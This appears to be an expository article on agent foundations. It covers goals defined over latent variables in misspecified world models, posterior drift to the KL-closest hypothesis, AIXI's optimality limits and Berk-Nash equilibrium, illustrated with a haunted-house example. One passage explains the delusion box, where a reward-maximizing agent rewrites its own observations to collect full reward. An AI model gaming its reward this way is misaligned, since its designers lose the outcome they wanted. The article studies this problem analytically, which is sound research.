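# Goals defined in a world model that is wrong, and what an agent with such a goal does

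## Goals, world models and what it means for a model to be wrong

Decision theory describes an agent as having a world model, which gives the probable results of each action, and a utility function, which scores those results. The agent takes the action with the best expected score. Textbooks usually treat the model and the utility function as separate, so that one can correct the model without changing the goal. They are not separate when the utility function scores things that exist only in the model. Agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealized agents, examines what such an agent pursues if its model is wrong.

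An agent wants the ghost in its house to be content, but ghosts don't exist. On some nights it hears knocking, which comes from the heating pipes as they cool. The agent's model instead attributes the knocking to the ghost, which it assumes knocks on seven nights out of ten when discontented and one night out of ten when content. If the agent starts with even odds that the ghost is content and then has a quiet night, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.75 that the ghost is content. The arithmetic is correct and the night really was quiet, but the 0.75 can't be right or wrong because there is no ghost.

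An agent can find out about the pipes and turn to its other concerns if its model includes a house without ghosts and its utility function gives that house a score. A house without ghosts has no unhappy ghosts, so nothing is amiss. The problem is harder for an agent whose model has a ghost in every version of the house. No observation can lead it to conclude that there is no ghost, and its utility function gives no score to the house it actually lives in. The problem is also worse the more the agent's behavior depends on the ghost. Someone who is honest and diligent because they believe dead ancestors are watching would lose their reason for both if they stopped believing it.

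### The parts of the agent

At each step *t* the agent takes an action $a_t$ and receives an observation $o_t$. The actions and observations so far make up its history $h_t$. Anything the agent receives as data is an observable, such as the knocks in the haunted house.

A hypothesis $\nu$ is a complete candidate description of the environment. It gives a probability $\nu(o_{1:t} \mid a_{1:t})$ to every sequence of observations for every course of action. Most hypotheses do this using latent variables, which are quantities assumed in order to explain the data and never observed by the agent. The ghost's mood is a latent variable, and so are the positions of the atoms in a tree for an agent that sees only the tree.

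The world model is the set $M$ of hypotheses that the agent can entertain, together with a prior probability $w(\nu)$ for each. After the history $h_t$, Bayes' rule turns the prior into a posterior:

$$w(\nu \mid h_t) = \frac{w(\nu)\,\nu(o_{1:t} \mid a_{1:t})}{\sum_{\nu' \in M} w(\nu')\,\nu'(o_{1:t} \mid a_{1:t})}$$

The sum in the denominator runs only over $M$, so the posterior probabilities add up to one even if every member of $M$ fits the data badly. The agent therefore cannot assign any probability to the possibility that no member of $M$ is correct.

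A policy $\pi$ is a rule that picks an action for each history. The agent chooses the policy with the highest expected utility, averaged over its hypotheses:

$$V(\pi) = \sum_{\nu \in M} w(\nu \mid h_t)\; \mathbb{E}_{\nu,\pi}(U)$$

This formula does not specify what kind of object $U$ takes as its input. Three answers appear in the literature, most of which is about variants of a single idealized agent.

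### What a utility function can be a function of

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined AIXI in 2000. It is a Bayesian agent that considers every computable environment, gives simpler ones exponentially more prior weight, and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer can run it, but theorists use it as an upper bound on what learning and planning could achieve (*From AGI to ASI*, 2026).

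AIXI's reward arrives as part of its observations, so its goal concerns what it receives. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, widen this to utility functions over whole histories of actions and observations:

$$V(\pi) = \sum_h P(h \mid \pi)\, u(h)$$

Here $P$ is the agent's mixture of hypotheses, and for infinite histories an integral replaces the sum. The utility function $u$ must be continuous, which roughly means that the far future can change the score only a little. Otherwise there may be no best policy. For example, if an agent earns 1 − 1/*t* for first pressing a button at step *t*, it always does better to wait one more step. For the haunted house, such a utility function might count quiet nights.

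Others place the goal inside the model. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, was responding to a thought experiment by Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau, in which an agent has access to a "delusion box", a device that lets it rewrite its own observations. An agent that scores observations has every reason to use the box. Hibbard compares this with his concern for his dogs. They are out of sight, he infers that they are resting in the kitchen, and what he cares about is how the dogs are, which no sound or image settles. His agent therefore finds the single most probable program $q_0$ given its history, and scores the runs $z$ of that program's internal states:

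$$u(h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h, q_0)\; u_{q_0}(h, z)$$

If the goal depends on only one true-or-false latent variable, the sum has only two terms. After the quiet night, the score for the house with the ghost is 0.75 times the utility of a contented ghost plus 0.25 times the utility of a discontented one.

The designer of such an agent has to write the goal before the agent learns $q_0$. Hibbard proposes writing the goal as specifications (descriptions, images, tables of numbers) that the agent later matches to structures in its learned model. He concedes that the specifications may match nothing, in which case the agent fails or keeps searching. He thinks the approach cannot work for arbitrary environments but should work for agents that people build for the physical world.

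The third option makes the hypothesis itself an input. One proposal for a utility-maximizing variant of AIXI reasons that if the world runs on a program $q$, then $q$ and the agent's actions together fix everything that happens, seen or unseen. The agent picks the policy that maximizes

$$\sum_{q \text{ consistent with } h_t} 2^{-\ell(q)}\; U(q, a^{\pi,q})$$

where $\ell(q)$ is the length of the program and $a^{\pi,q}$ is the sequence of actions that the policy produces when $q$ supplies the observations. $U$ must have a bounded range, or the sum may not converge. To find out whether the ghost is content, $U$ would run each program and look for a ghost in it.

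All these formulas return a number whether or not any hypothesis is true, but they differ in whether they give a score to what actually happens. The agent that counts quiet nights has an actual history, and $u$ gives that history a definite value even if everything in $M$ is false. A bad model leads this agent to choose badly, but its goal is still well defined. For a goal about latent variables, the actual outcome has a score only if the relevant variable refers to something in the world. Hibbard's dogs exist, so an agent with odd beliefs about the rest of the universe could still treat them well or badly. A utility function over programs depends most on a hypothesis being true, because it gives the real world a score only if the real world is one of the programs.

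In discussing programs that stop making predictions partway, Wyeth and Hutter point out that one can read AIXI's hypotheses either as literal candidates for the process that generates the data or as forecasters whose predictions the agent pools without assuming that any hypothesis is true. A goal over histories makes sense under either reading, but a goal over latent variables or programs seems to need the literal one, since anyone who treats a hypothesis as a mere forecaster has no reason to care what happens inside it.

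### Realizability

Let $\mu$ be the true environment. Realizability is the assumption that the world model contains it with positive prior probability:

$$\text{some } \nu \in M \text{ has } w(\nu) > 0 \text{ and } \nu(o_{1:t} \mid a_{1:t}) = \mu(o_{1:t} \mid a_{1:t}) \text{ for all } t,\, a_{1:t},\, o_{1:t}$$

Game theorists call the same property a grain of truth. A world model is misspecified if no such $\nu$ exists.

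The definition compares only predictions, so a hypothesis that a ghost knocks exactly when cooling pipes would knock satisfies it, even though there is no ghost. Realizability in this sense is therefore not enough to ensure that a model is right about the latent variables a goal mentions. It is not strictly necessary either, because a model can be false as a whole and still be right about those variables, as the dogs example shows. But most of the theory depends on realizability. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) note in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of what is missing from the theory of agents that are part of their world, that all existing optimality results for AIXI's actions require it. Without it, AIXI still has a guarantee about its predictions but none about its actions.

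### Why an agent inside its world lacks the true hypothesis

AIXI acts on its environment from outside, like a person playing a video game. A real agent is part of its environment, which makes it hard for the agent to hold the true hypothesis about that environment.

One is size. *Embedded World-Models*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is the web version of part of the same survey. It argues that a model of the world in every detail would include the agent in every detail, so the agent's model of itself would have to be as big as the whole agent. Demski and Garrabrant acknowledge a gap in this argument, which is that a small agent might know the true physics and the initial conditions but be unable to work out most of what follows from them. But to update by Bayes' rule, the agent needs the probability that each hypothesis gives to each observation. If it cannot compute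 those probabilities for the true description, that description is of little use to it as a hypothesis.

Self-reference causes a different problem. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone who must map the final route of a road under construction, while the builders read the map and deliberately build a different route. More storage would not help the mapmaker. Players of rock-paper-scissors face a similar problem if each tries to win and can predict the other better than chance.

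For AIXI, computability is also an obstacle, because AIXI is uncomputable and its hypotheses are all computable. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study a version of AIXI that tries to predict its own actions as well as its percepts, so its history comes from a process outside its hypothesis class. They show that its predictions of percepts can fail even when the environment follows a simple rule. In their example, the environment returns each action as the next percept, yet for some sequences of actions, the probability that the agent's mixture gives to the actual percepts falls to zero. This is a worst-case result, because an adversary picks the actions and the agent itself might never produce them. A standard rescaling of the probabilities also restores learning when the environment is deterministic.

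Being part of the world does not rule out realizability in principle. A reflective oracle is a hypothetical device that answers questions about machines which may themselves consult the same device, and it answers at random wherever a definite answer would produce a contradiction. With such an oracle, a version of AIXI belongs to the same class as the environments it reasons about. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) builds on this to describe agents that predict their own actions as part of the universe and still have a grain of truth, over a class that includes every computable universe. These constructions require unlimited computing power, which no physical agent has, so a physical agent's model is normally misspecified.

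### Faults that resemble misspecification

An agent with too little data can also have false beliefs. Suppose the agent's model gives the ghost and the pipes equal odds, and the agent has slept in the house once. The next morning it may well think the ghost is more likely. Its model isn't wrong, though, and more nights will help, because Bayesian predictions converge to the truth under realizability, as Meulemans and colleagues note.

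When the true hypothesis has a low prior, the same thing happens more slowly, and we can bound the extra loss. The agent's mixture assigns any data at least $w(\nu)$ times the probability that $\nu$ assigns them, so the agent's total logarithmic predictive loss exceeds that of $\nu$ by at most $\log(1/w(\nu))$. If the pipes hypothesis starts with a prior of one in a thousand, the low prior adds at most about ten bits of loss. If that hypothesis also assigns each night's observations twice the probability that the ghost hypothesis does, ten nights raise its odds from 1:999 to slightly better than even. If the prior is exactly zero, the model is misspecified. The bound is then infinite, and no number of nights makes a difference.

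A goal defined in a wrong model can also be confused with a utility function that states the wrong wish. Suppose the designer wanted the household to sleep well and wrote "keep the ghost content" as a stand-in. Correcting every error in the model would not turn that into the designer's wish. The delusion box is a clearer case, because there a better model makes the outcome worse. In Ring and Orseau's argument, as Hibbard reports it, if the box exists, the agent expects full reward from using it and less than full reward on average from leaving it alone. Exploring can make the agent arbitrarily confident that the box exists, and at some point using it has the higher expected reward. A useful test is to imagine giving the agent the true hypothesis and ask whether the fault remains. With the delusion box it does, because the agent is already right about the box. The test is harder to run with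 the ghost, because the utility function may not be defined for the true hypothesis.

### The path of the error

In the misspecified house, the error starts in the agent's beliefs. None of its hypotheses is true, so it typically drifts towards the one that predicts the knocks least badly, as measured by KL divergence. This may be a detailed theory of the ghost's temperament. Because the theory implies that incense will help, the agent burns it every evening and collects no data on evenings without it. The agent can use the knocks to correct its forecasts of knocking, but it can't correct its estimate of the ghost's mood in the same way, because it never observes the mood and nothing real corresponds to it. This difficulty is known as the pointers problem. Then a plumber offers to replace the pipes. This situation is off-model, meaning that the agent's hypotheses were never fitted to anything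 like it or do not describe it at all. The agent must still accept the offer or refuse it for the sake of the ghost.

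## What the agent comes to believe when no hypothesis is true

Suppose an agent lies awake in the haunted house and only listens, so nothing it does affects the knocking. The pipes knock on 40 percent of nights, independently from night to night. The agent considers two hypotheses, both false. In one, a content ghost knocks on 10 percent of nights, and in the other, a discontented ghost knocks on 70 percent. In both, the ghost's mood never changes. If the agent starts with even odds and hears forty knocks in a hundred nights, Bayes' rule gives odds of about 150,000 to 1 that the ghost is discontented. If it had heard only thirty, it would be even surer that the ghost was content. The favored hypothesis changes at about 36 knocks, so a small change in the boiler's settings can reverse the agent's conclusion by changing how often the pipes knock.

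### The drift towards the closest hypothesis

KL divergence measures how badly a hypothesis $\nu$ predicts data that come from the true environment $\mu$. For a single observation $x$ it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\nu) = \sum_x \mu(x)\,\ln\frac{\mu(x)}{\nu(x)}$$

This is how much lower the log-likelihood of an observation is under $\nu$ than under the truth, $\mu$, on average. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. The divergence is zero only if $\nu$ gives the same probabilities as $\mu$, and it is infinite if $\nu$ gives probability zero to something that can happen. In the haunted house, it is 0.192 for the discontented ghost and 0.311 for the content one.

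To see why the smaller number wins, take the logarithm of Bayes' rule for two hypotheses:

$$\ln\frac{w(\nu_1 \mid o_{1:t})}{w(\nu_2 \mid o_{1:t})} = \ln\frac{w(\nu_1)}{w(\nu_2)} + \sum_{i=1}^{t} \ln\frac{\nu_1(o_i)}{\nu_2(o_i)}$$

Each observation adds one term to the sum. The average size of a term, over data from $\mu$, is

$$\sum_x \mu(x)\ln\frac{\nu_1(x)}{\nu_2(x)} = \mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\nu_2) - \mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\nu_1)$$

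By the law of large numbers, the sum after $t$ observations is roughly $t$ times this difference, so the odds grow exponentially in favor of the hypothesis with the smaller divergence. In the house, the difference is 0.119 nats a night. After a hundred nights the sum is about 11.9 nats, which multiplies the odds by $e^{11.9}$, or about 150,000.

The agent can't calculate either divergence because it doesn't know $\mu$. The odds depend only on the difference between the divergences, so the agent can't tell from the odds how far both hypotheses are from the truth. Its certainty grows in the same way whether the divergences are 0.1 and 0.2 nats or 50.1 and 50.2 nats.

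This argument is already a proof when there are finitely many hypotheses and a single one is closest. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, note that it carries over to countably many hypotheses, where the posterior probability of the set of closest ones goes to 1. The general result goes back to Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) states it for any open set of hypotheses that contains all the closest ones: with probability one, the posterior probability of that set goes to 1.

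A model with a continuum of hypotheses needs extra conditions, because infinitely many bad hypotheses might jointly keep a share of the posterior even though each one would be ruled out on its own. *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) treats the denominator and numerator of Bayes' rule separately. For the denominator, the prior must give positive probability to hypotheses whose divergence is arbitrarily near the minimum. The total likelihood then cannot shrink exponentially relative to that of the closest hypothesis. For the numerator, the combined likelihood of the hypotheses outside a neighborhood of the closest one must shrink exponentially relative to that same likelihood. If the model is compact, which for a set of parameters means closed and bounded, finitely many small regions cover everything outside the neighborhood, and the proof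 rules them out one by one. The proof also needs certain averages of likelihood ratios to be finite and a small excess divergence to imply a small distance from the closest hypothesis.

The condition on the prior is not enough on its own, and Ramamoorthi and colleagues give counterexamples. In *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (2006), Kleijn and van der Vaart prove a similar result for models with infinitely many parameters, with a limit on the model's complexity helping to determine how fast the posterior converges. The review *Bernstein - von Mises theorem and misspecified models* (2022) also reports exceptions in simulations, where the posteriors of some models that are not closed under mixing settled on a mixture of hypotheses that approximated the truth better than the closest single hypothesis did.

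### Ties and near-ties

If two hypotheses are equally close to the truth, the log-odds have no drift. Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, work this out for a fair coin and two hypotheses, one with a 40 percent chance of heads and one with 60 percent. Each head multiplies the odds on the 60 percent hypothesis by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5, so the posterior depends only on the difference between the numbers of heads and tails. After many tosses, the posterior is usually close to 0 or 1, even though the tosses contain no evidence for either hypothesis over the other. This happens because the difference typically grows with the square root of the number of tosses, and a difference of twelve is enough to give one hypothesis a posterior above 99 percent. The posterior lies between 1 and 99 percent in only 27 percent of cases after 1,000 tosses, and in 0.9 percent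 after a million.

Two agents with this model who toss the same fair coin separately can therefore end up certain of opposite hypotheses. An agent who keeps tossing will alternate forever between near-certainty of one hypothesis and near-certainty of the other, because the lead of heads over tails is a random walk without drift, which returns to zero infinitely often. Berk's original paper gives an example in which the posterior does not converge in any sense over the set of closest hypotheses.

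An agent's beliefs can oscillate without a tie if the data are not independent. Suppose heads and tails alternate in runs of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. The share of heads then keeps moving between about one third and two thirds. If an agent treats the tosses as independent and estimates the coin's bias from them, its estimate keeps moving over about the same range.

A near-tie between hypotheses has the same effect as an exact tie for a long time. Yang and Zhu replace the 40 percent hypothesis with one of 42 percent, which is closer to the truth than 60 percent, so the agent eventually settles on it. But after 1,000 tosses, the agent is still more than 99 percent sure of the worse hypothesis in 14.8 percent of cases. The chance of this mistake stays above 1 percent up to 11,611 tosses.

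Yang and Zhu suggest that the same mechanism is a major reason why biologists obtain very high probabilities for evolutionary trees. The first Bayesian analysis of this kind gave a tree of five ape species a probability of 0.9999, based on 739 DNA sites. That tree was biologically reasonable, but in other cases the same data have yielded conflicting trees under different models of evolution. *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (2020) documents similar overconfidence in macroeconomics and neuroscience, where nearly all the probability went to one model although other measures of fit showed little difference between the candidates.

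Settling on one of several tied hypotheses can also make predictions worse. In an example from *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models* (2025), three outcomes are equally likely, and each of three hypotheses gives one outcome a probability of 1/5 and the other two 2/5 each. Each hypothesis has a divergence of 0.049 nats from the truth, but an even mixture of the three gives every outcome its true probability of 1/3. A Bayesian agent with even priors starts at this mixture but moves away from it, because each outcome halves the relative weight of the hypothesis that gave it 1/5. Over many observations, the gaps between the outcome counts tend to grow, and usually one hypothesis ends up with almost all the weight.

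Ties behave differently when the tied hypotheses make identical predictions but explain the data differently. Jin (2026), in *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives*, describes a worker with an unsuccessful career who considers every combination of ability and circumstances. Zero ability explains her results perfectly, and so does positive ability that her circumstances exactly cancel. Zero ability fits whatever the circumstances were, so the combinations that nearly fit form a strip around a line. The other explanation requires both quantities to have exact values, so its near-fits form a disc around a point. As data accumulate, both regions shrink, but the disc shrinks faster, so the posterior odds in favor of zero ability grow with the square root of the number of observations. This matters for an agent whose utility function refers to ability, because its belief about ability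 depends partly on how its model arranges the parameters.

### Bounded loss and its limits

One guarantee does not depend on realizability. The limit on what a low prior can cost, $\ln(1/w(\nu))$ in total log loss, holds wherever the data come from. Write $\xi$ for the agent's mixture of hypotheses and $\mathrm{KL}_n$ for the divergence over a whole sequence of $n$ observations. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}_n(\mu\,\|\,\xi) \le \min_{\nu \in M}\left[\mathrm{KL}_n(\mu\,\|\,\nu) + \ln\frac{1}{w(\nu)}\right]$$

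*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) shows that for $N$ hypotheses with equal priors, the agent's total log loss on any sequence exceeds that of the best hypothesis by at most $\ln N$. So if the mixture predicts badly, the model contains no good hypothesis, as *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009) points out. The agent with two biased-coin hypotheses may swing forever between certainty in one and certainty in the other, but its total loss never exceeds that of the better hypothesis by more than $\ln 2$, or one bit.

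This guarantee compares the agent only with its own hypotheses. If the closest hypothesis loses 0.192 nats a night against the truth, the agent loses roughly 192 nats over a thousand nights, to within the constant. The bound also requires every hypothesis to have positive prior weight, which is impossible in a very large class. Ryabko (2016), in *Universality of Bayesian mixture predictors*, describes classes for which some predictor matches the best member in the long run, while every Bayesian mixture stays worse by a large constant in average log loss. The guarantee is also for logarithmic loss. Hutter, in *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet*, proves bounds for other kinds of loss, including winnings in games of chance, but assumes that the truth belongs to the class.

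In the version of their work on MIRI's website, Demski and Garrabrant list what may go wrong when realizability fails. The agent's posteriors may never stop oscillating, and its probabilities may be badly calibrated, meaning that they do not match actual frequencies. Its estimates of the mean and other statistics can be wrong by any amount, and it may misjudge latent variables or fail to work out what causes what.

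Calibration fails in the coin example, where the agent spends long periods expecting heads 60 percent of the time and gets them half the time. The agent's error bars are also unreliable. When a model is right, a 95 percent interval from the posterior covers the true parameter in about 95 percent of large samples. In the review *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, Jewson (2026) explains that when the model is wrong, such intervals generally do not cover even the closest parameter at the stated rate, because the posterior's width no longer matches how much estimates vary between samples. More data generally doesn't repair the effects of misspecification.

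An invented lottery shows how far the agent's estimate of a mean can be from the truth. The lottery pays 0 or 1 with equal probability, so its true mean is 0.5. The agent has two hypotheses. One assigns probability 0.7 to a payout of 0 and 0.3 to a payout of 1. The other assigns 0.49 to each of those payouts and 0.02 to an imaginary prize of 1,000. The hypothesis with the imaginary prize has a divergence of 0.020 nats and the other has 0.087, so the agent becomes convinced of the former and estimates the lottery's mean at 20.49. If the imaginary prize is a million, the estimate is about 20,000 and the divergence is still 0.020.

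The agent cannot check its estimates of latent variables against frequencies in the data, because it never observes those variables. Its certainty about the ghost's mood is an extreme example.

### The goal as the closest hypothesis scores it

Suppose the agent has a single closest hypothesis $\nu^*$, the posterior has concentrated on it, and the utility function is bounded and varies continuously with the hypothesis. The expected utility of a policy then approaches the value that $\nu^*$ gives it:

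$$V(\pi) \;\to\; \mathbb{E}_{\nu^*,\pi}(U)$$

In the long run the agent does whatever would be best if $\nu^*$ were true. The agent selects $\nu^*$ by its log-likelihood on the data, without using the utility function.

Imagine two coins glued together so that they always land the same way up. Someone tosses them again and again, and each time the agent observes the number of heads, which is 0 or 2 with equal probability and never 1. The agent doesn't know about the glue. It considers only hypotheses on which the coins land independently, each with the same chance $t$ of heads, so that the number of heads has the distribution Binomial(2, $t$). The divergence of such a hypothesis is

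$$\mathrm{KL}(t) = \tfrac12\ln\frac{0.5}{(1-t)^2} + \tfrac12\ln\frac{0.5}{t^2} = -\ln\big(2t(1-t)\big)$$

The minimum is at $t = 0.5$, where the divergence is $\ln 2$, or 0.693 nats.

| Number of heads | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Closest hypothesis, $t = 0.5$ | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Jin's modern version of Berk's theorem does not apply here, because it requires every hypothesis to allow exactly the outcomes that can really occur, but we can check the convergence directly. With a uniform prior on $t$, the posterior after $n$ tosses of the pair, $k$ of them with two heads, is Beta($2k+1$, $2(n-k)+1$). It narrows around $k/n$, which tends to 0.5.

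If the agent's utility is the number of heads, its error does no harm. The closest hypothesis gives an expected value of 0.25 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 = 1, and the true expected value is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.

Suppose that before every toss the agent chooses between a sure 0.3 and a bet that pays 1 if exactly one head comes up. The bet never pays, but under the closest hypothesis it is worth 0.5, so the agent takes it and gives up 0.3 each time, forever. Evidence makes the agent's estimate worse. Under the uniform prior, it values the bet at 1/3 before any tosses, and at 0.488 after ten tosses with no heads and ten with two.

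This follows from the formula for the divergence, which is minus the logarithm of $2t(1-t)$, the probability that the hypothesis gives to exactly one head. Within this model, the closest hypothesis is therefore the one that gives the most probability to the only outcome that never happens. An agent with $t = 0.9$ would value the bet at 0.18 and rightly turn it down, but it would expect two heads on 81 percent of tosses, which fits the data poorly. To turn down the bet, an agent needs $t$ below 0.184 or above 0.816. All those hypotheses have divergences above 1.2 nats, so each toss lowers their log posterior odds against $t = 0.5$ by at least half a nat on average, and their posterior probability soon becomes negligible.

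If $t = 0.5$, the probability of twenty tosses without a mixed result is less than one in a million. A statistician who saw this would suspect the model, but the agent can't, because Bayes' rule only compares hypotheses within the model, and every other value of $t$ makes a balanced record of zeros and twos even less probable. An agent that scored hypotheses by their betting losses instead of their likelihood would turn the bet down, since the hypotheses that imply refusing it would score best. Jewson describes updates of this general kind and notes that, under misspecification, a different loss leads to a different parameter.

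Statisticians and economists call $\nu^*$ the pseudo-true value and often accept it as the thing to estimate. *True and Pseudo True Parameters* (2024) points out that this replaces the quantity of economic interest with a different one. It also warns that the data do not identify the quantity of interest at all unless one restricts how wrong the model may be. In the bet, the agent can learn the best value of $t$ as precisely as it likes, but it needs to know how often exactly one head comes up.

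### How far wrong the value can be

A standard result, Pinsker's inequality, limits how much two distributions can disagree about any event $A$ when their divergence is small:

$$|\mu(A) - \nu(A)| \le \sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\nu)}$$

The divergence has to be in nats. It follows that if a utility function of the outcome ranges over an interval of length $B$, its expected values under $\mu$ and $\nu$ differ by at most

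$$B\,\sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\nu)}$$

For the glued coins, the square root is $\sqrt{0.693/2} = 0.589$. The bet has a range of 1, so the bound on the error is 0.589, and the agent misvalues the bet by 0.5. The number of heads has a range of 2, so the bound is 1.18, but the actual error is zero. Low divergence is therefore sufficient for accurate values but not necessary.

A bound of 0.589 on the error is too loose to guarantee that the agent chooses correctly. The closest hypothesis values the bet 0.2 above the sure payment, so the agent would be right to take the bet if the error were smaller than 0.2. Pinsker's inequality would guarantee an error that small if the divergence were below 2 × 0.2² = 0.08 nats, but the actual divergence is more than eight times as large. When an agent relies on $\nu^*$ to choose between any two options whose utilities both have range $B$, it loses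 at most $2B\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$ compared with the better option, because it can overvalue one and undervalue the other by up to $B\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$ each.

A slightly wrong model is good enough in this sense, but the guarantee requires a bounded utility function. The divergence in the invented lottery was only 0.020 nats, but with a prize of 1,000 the bound allows an error of about 100, and the bound grows in proportion to the prize. Berk's theorem doesn't remove this difficulty. *Mislearning from Censored Data* (2018) notes that the theorem allows the posterior to put less and less probability on more and more extreme values as data accumulate. The posterior average of a quantity may then fail to converge to that quantity's value at the closest hypothesis, even though nearly all the probability is close to that hypothesis.

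The inequality also covers only events in the data, such as the number of heads or knocks, and not the ghost's mood. It applies only to data from the same distribution. If someone dissolves the glue or replaces the pipes, $\mu$ changes, and a small divergence from the old $\mu$ does not guarantee a small divergence from the new one.

The agent also cannot tell from its posterior how large the bound is. With $t = 0.5$ it loses an average of $\ln 4$, or 1.39 nats, per toss of the glued coins. Half of that is randomness that no predictor could remove and half comes from the model's error, but the total is the same as for a correct model of a noisier source. Someone outside the model could estimate the divergence by counting how often each result occurs, but an agent that assigns probability only within $M$ has no hypothesis under which that count would matter.

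### What this means for AIXI

The glued coins would not mislead AIXI, because a pair of coins that always match is a simple computable environment. AIXI's model is misspecified if the environment is uncomputable. In that case, the bounded-loss guarantee still covers its predictions but not its actions.

According to *From AGI to ASI*, AIXI's best-known optimality property is that it maximizes expected cumulative reward averaged over all computable environments, weighted by its prior. Uncomputable environments contribute nothing to that average. Demski and Garrabrant regard the result as fairly trivial even for computable environments, because it nearly repeats the definition of AIXI. Meulemans and colleagues add Pareto optimality, which also compares policies only on environments in this class. It means that no other policy does at least as well in all of them and better in at least one.

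A more useful guarantee would be asymptotic optimality, which means that the agent eventually acts as well as if it had known the true environment from the start. AIXI lacks this guarantee even when the true environment is among its hypotheses. *AIXIjs* (2017) states a theorem that no Bayes-optimal policy is asymptotically optimal in every environment of a class that includes all computable environments. This is because the agent explores too little. If its prior makes an action look bad, it may never try that action and so never collect the data that would correct the prior. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) constructs priors of the kind AIXI uses that make it behave very badly. AIXI can also score arbitrarily close to the minimum on the standard formal measure of intelligence when the measure uses a different prior of this kind from AIXI's own. The paper concludes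 that this undermines all optimality results for AIXI known at the time.

More exploration helps, for example through Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its posterior, acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true, and then picks again. Demski and Garrabrant report an asymptotic optimality result for a version of AIXI that does this, in environments that behave like any stochastic Turing machine. The result again assumes realizability, and they write "We don't know" about whether AIXI performs well without that assumption.

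If some computable hypothesis diverges only slightly per observation from the uncomputable truth, Pinsker's inequality implies that the mixture's forecasts of the next observation are close to the truth on average, and so are its expected values for bounded utilities of that observation. But this average covers only the observations that AIXI's own actions produce, so there is no such bound for actions it never takes.

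## When the agent's own actions produce its evidence

The agent that lay awake listening to the pipes had no effect on its data, but an agent that acts does. Its actions determine what it observes, its observations determine which hypothesis is closest to the truth, and the closest hypothesis determines how it acts next. Berk's theorem assumes a fixed source of data, so it doesn't establish where this loop ends.

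### Smoke and hymns

Suppose the agent in the haunted house wants quiet nights. Every evening it either fills the house with incense smoke (S) or sings hymns (H). It assumes that a ghost that likes smoke dislikes hymns to the same degree, so its hypotheses differ only in a number $t$, the ghost's taste for smoke. In its model, a night is quiet with probability $t$ after smoke and $1-t$ after hymns. In reality the pipes make the noise, and the true probabilities of a quiet night, $p_S$ after smoke and $p_H$ after hymns, are unrelated. The model is misspecified unless $p_S + p_H = 1$.

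Under this model, a quiet night after smoke and a noisy night after hymns are equally good evidence that the ghost likes smoke. The closest hypothesis therefore sets $t$ to the combined share of such nights. If the agent burns incense on a share $w$ of evenings, then in the long run

$$t = w\,p_S + (1-w)(1-p_H)$$

The agent burns incense if $t$ is above 0.5 and sings if it is below.

Let the true rates be 0.6 for smoke and 0.9 for hymns. An agent that always burns incense arrives at $t = 0.6$. It correctly expects smoke to work on 60 percent of nights, but it expects hymns to work on only 40 percent and never checks. So it keeps burning incense and gets three fewer quiet nights in ten than it would by singing. An agent that always sings arrives at $t = 0.1$, expects hymns to work on 90 percent of nights, and keeps singing.

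The agent with the incense habit sees no misfit in its data because there is none. The hypothesis $t = 0.6$ perfectly predicts the nights after smoke. An outside statistician could have detected the problem with the glued coins by counting results, but would find nothing wrong with this agent's records.

Which habit the agent falls into depends on chance. Suppose it starts with a uniform prior over $t$ and burns incense whenever its estimate is exactly 0.5. The amount by which its evidence for smoke exceeds its evidence for hymns is then a random walk, and the probability that it ends up burning incense forever works out to 0.36. If it sings instead when its estimate is 0.5, that probability is only 0.04.

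Trying hymns can correct the agent's preference for smoke, but only if it sings on more than one evening in five. With these rates $t = 0.1 + 0.5w$, which is above 0.5 as long as $w$ is above 0.8. An agent that sings one evening in ten arrives at $t = 0.55$ and still prefers smoke, although its own records show hymns working on 90 percent of nights and smoke on 60. No hypothesis in its model allows both figures, and the evenings with smoke outweigh the others because there are more of them. A purely Bayesian agent can't add the missing hypothesis, as Fudenberg and Lanzani (2023) note in *Which misspecifications persist*, so it would have to test its model by some means other than Bayesian updating.

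The agent also sees no reason to experiment. Under its model, an evening of smoke reveals as much about $t$ as an evening of hymns, so it would see no value in singing to find out, even if it cared a great deal about the future. An agent that treated the two rates as separate unknowns could also get stuck on smoke if it never sang, but singing one evening in ten would be enough to correct it.

### Berk-Nash equilibrium

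Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, give a general definition of such self-sustaining behavior. Let $\sigma(a)$ be the share of the time that the agent takes action $a$, and let $\mu(y \mid a)$ and $\nu(y \mid a)$ be the probabilities of outcome $y$ after $a$ under the truth and under a hypothesis. The divergence of the hypothesis now depends on what the agent does:

$$K(\sigma, \nu) = \sum_a \sigma(a)\; \mathrm{KL}\big(\mu(\cdot \mid a)\,\|\,\nu(\cdot \mid a)\big)$$

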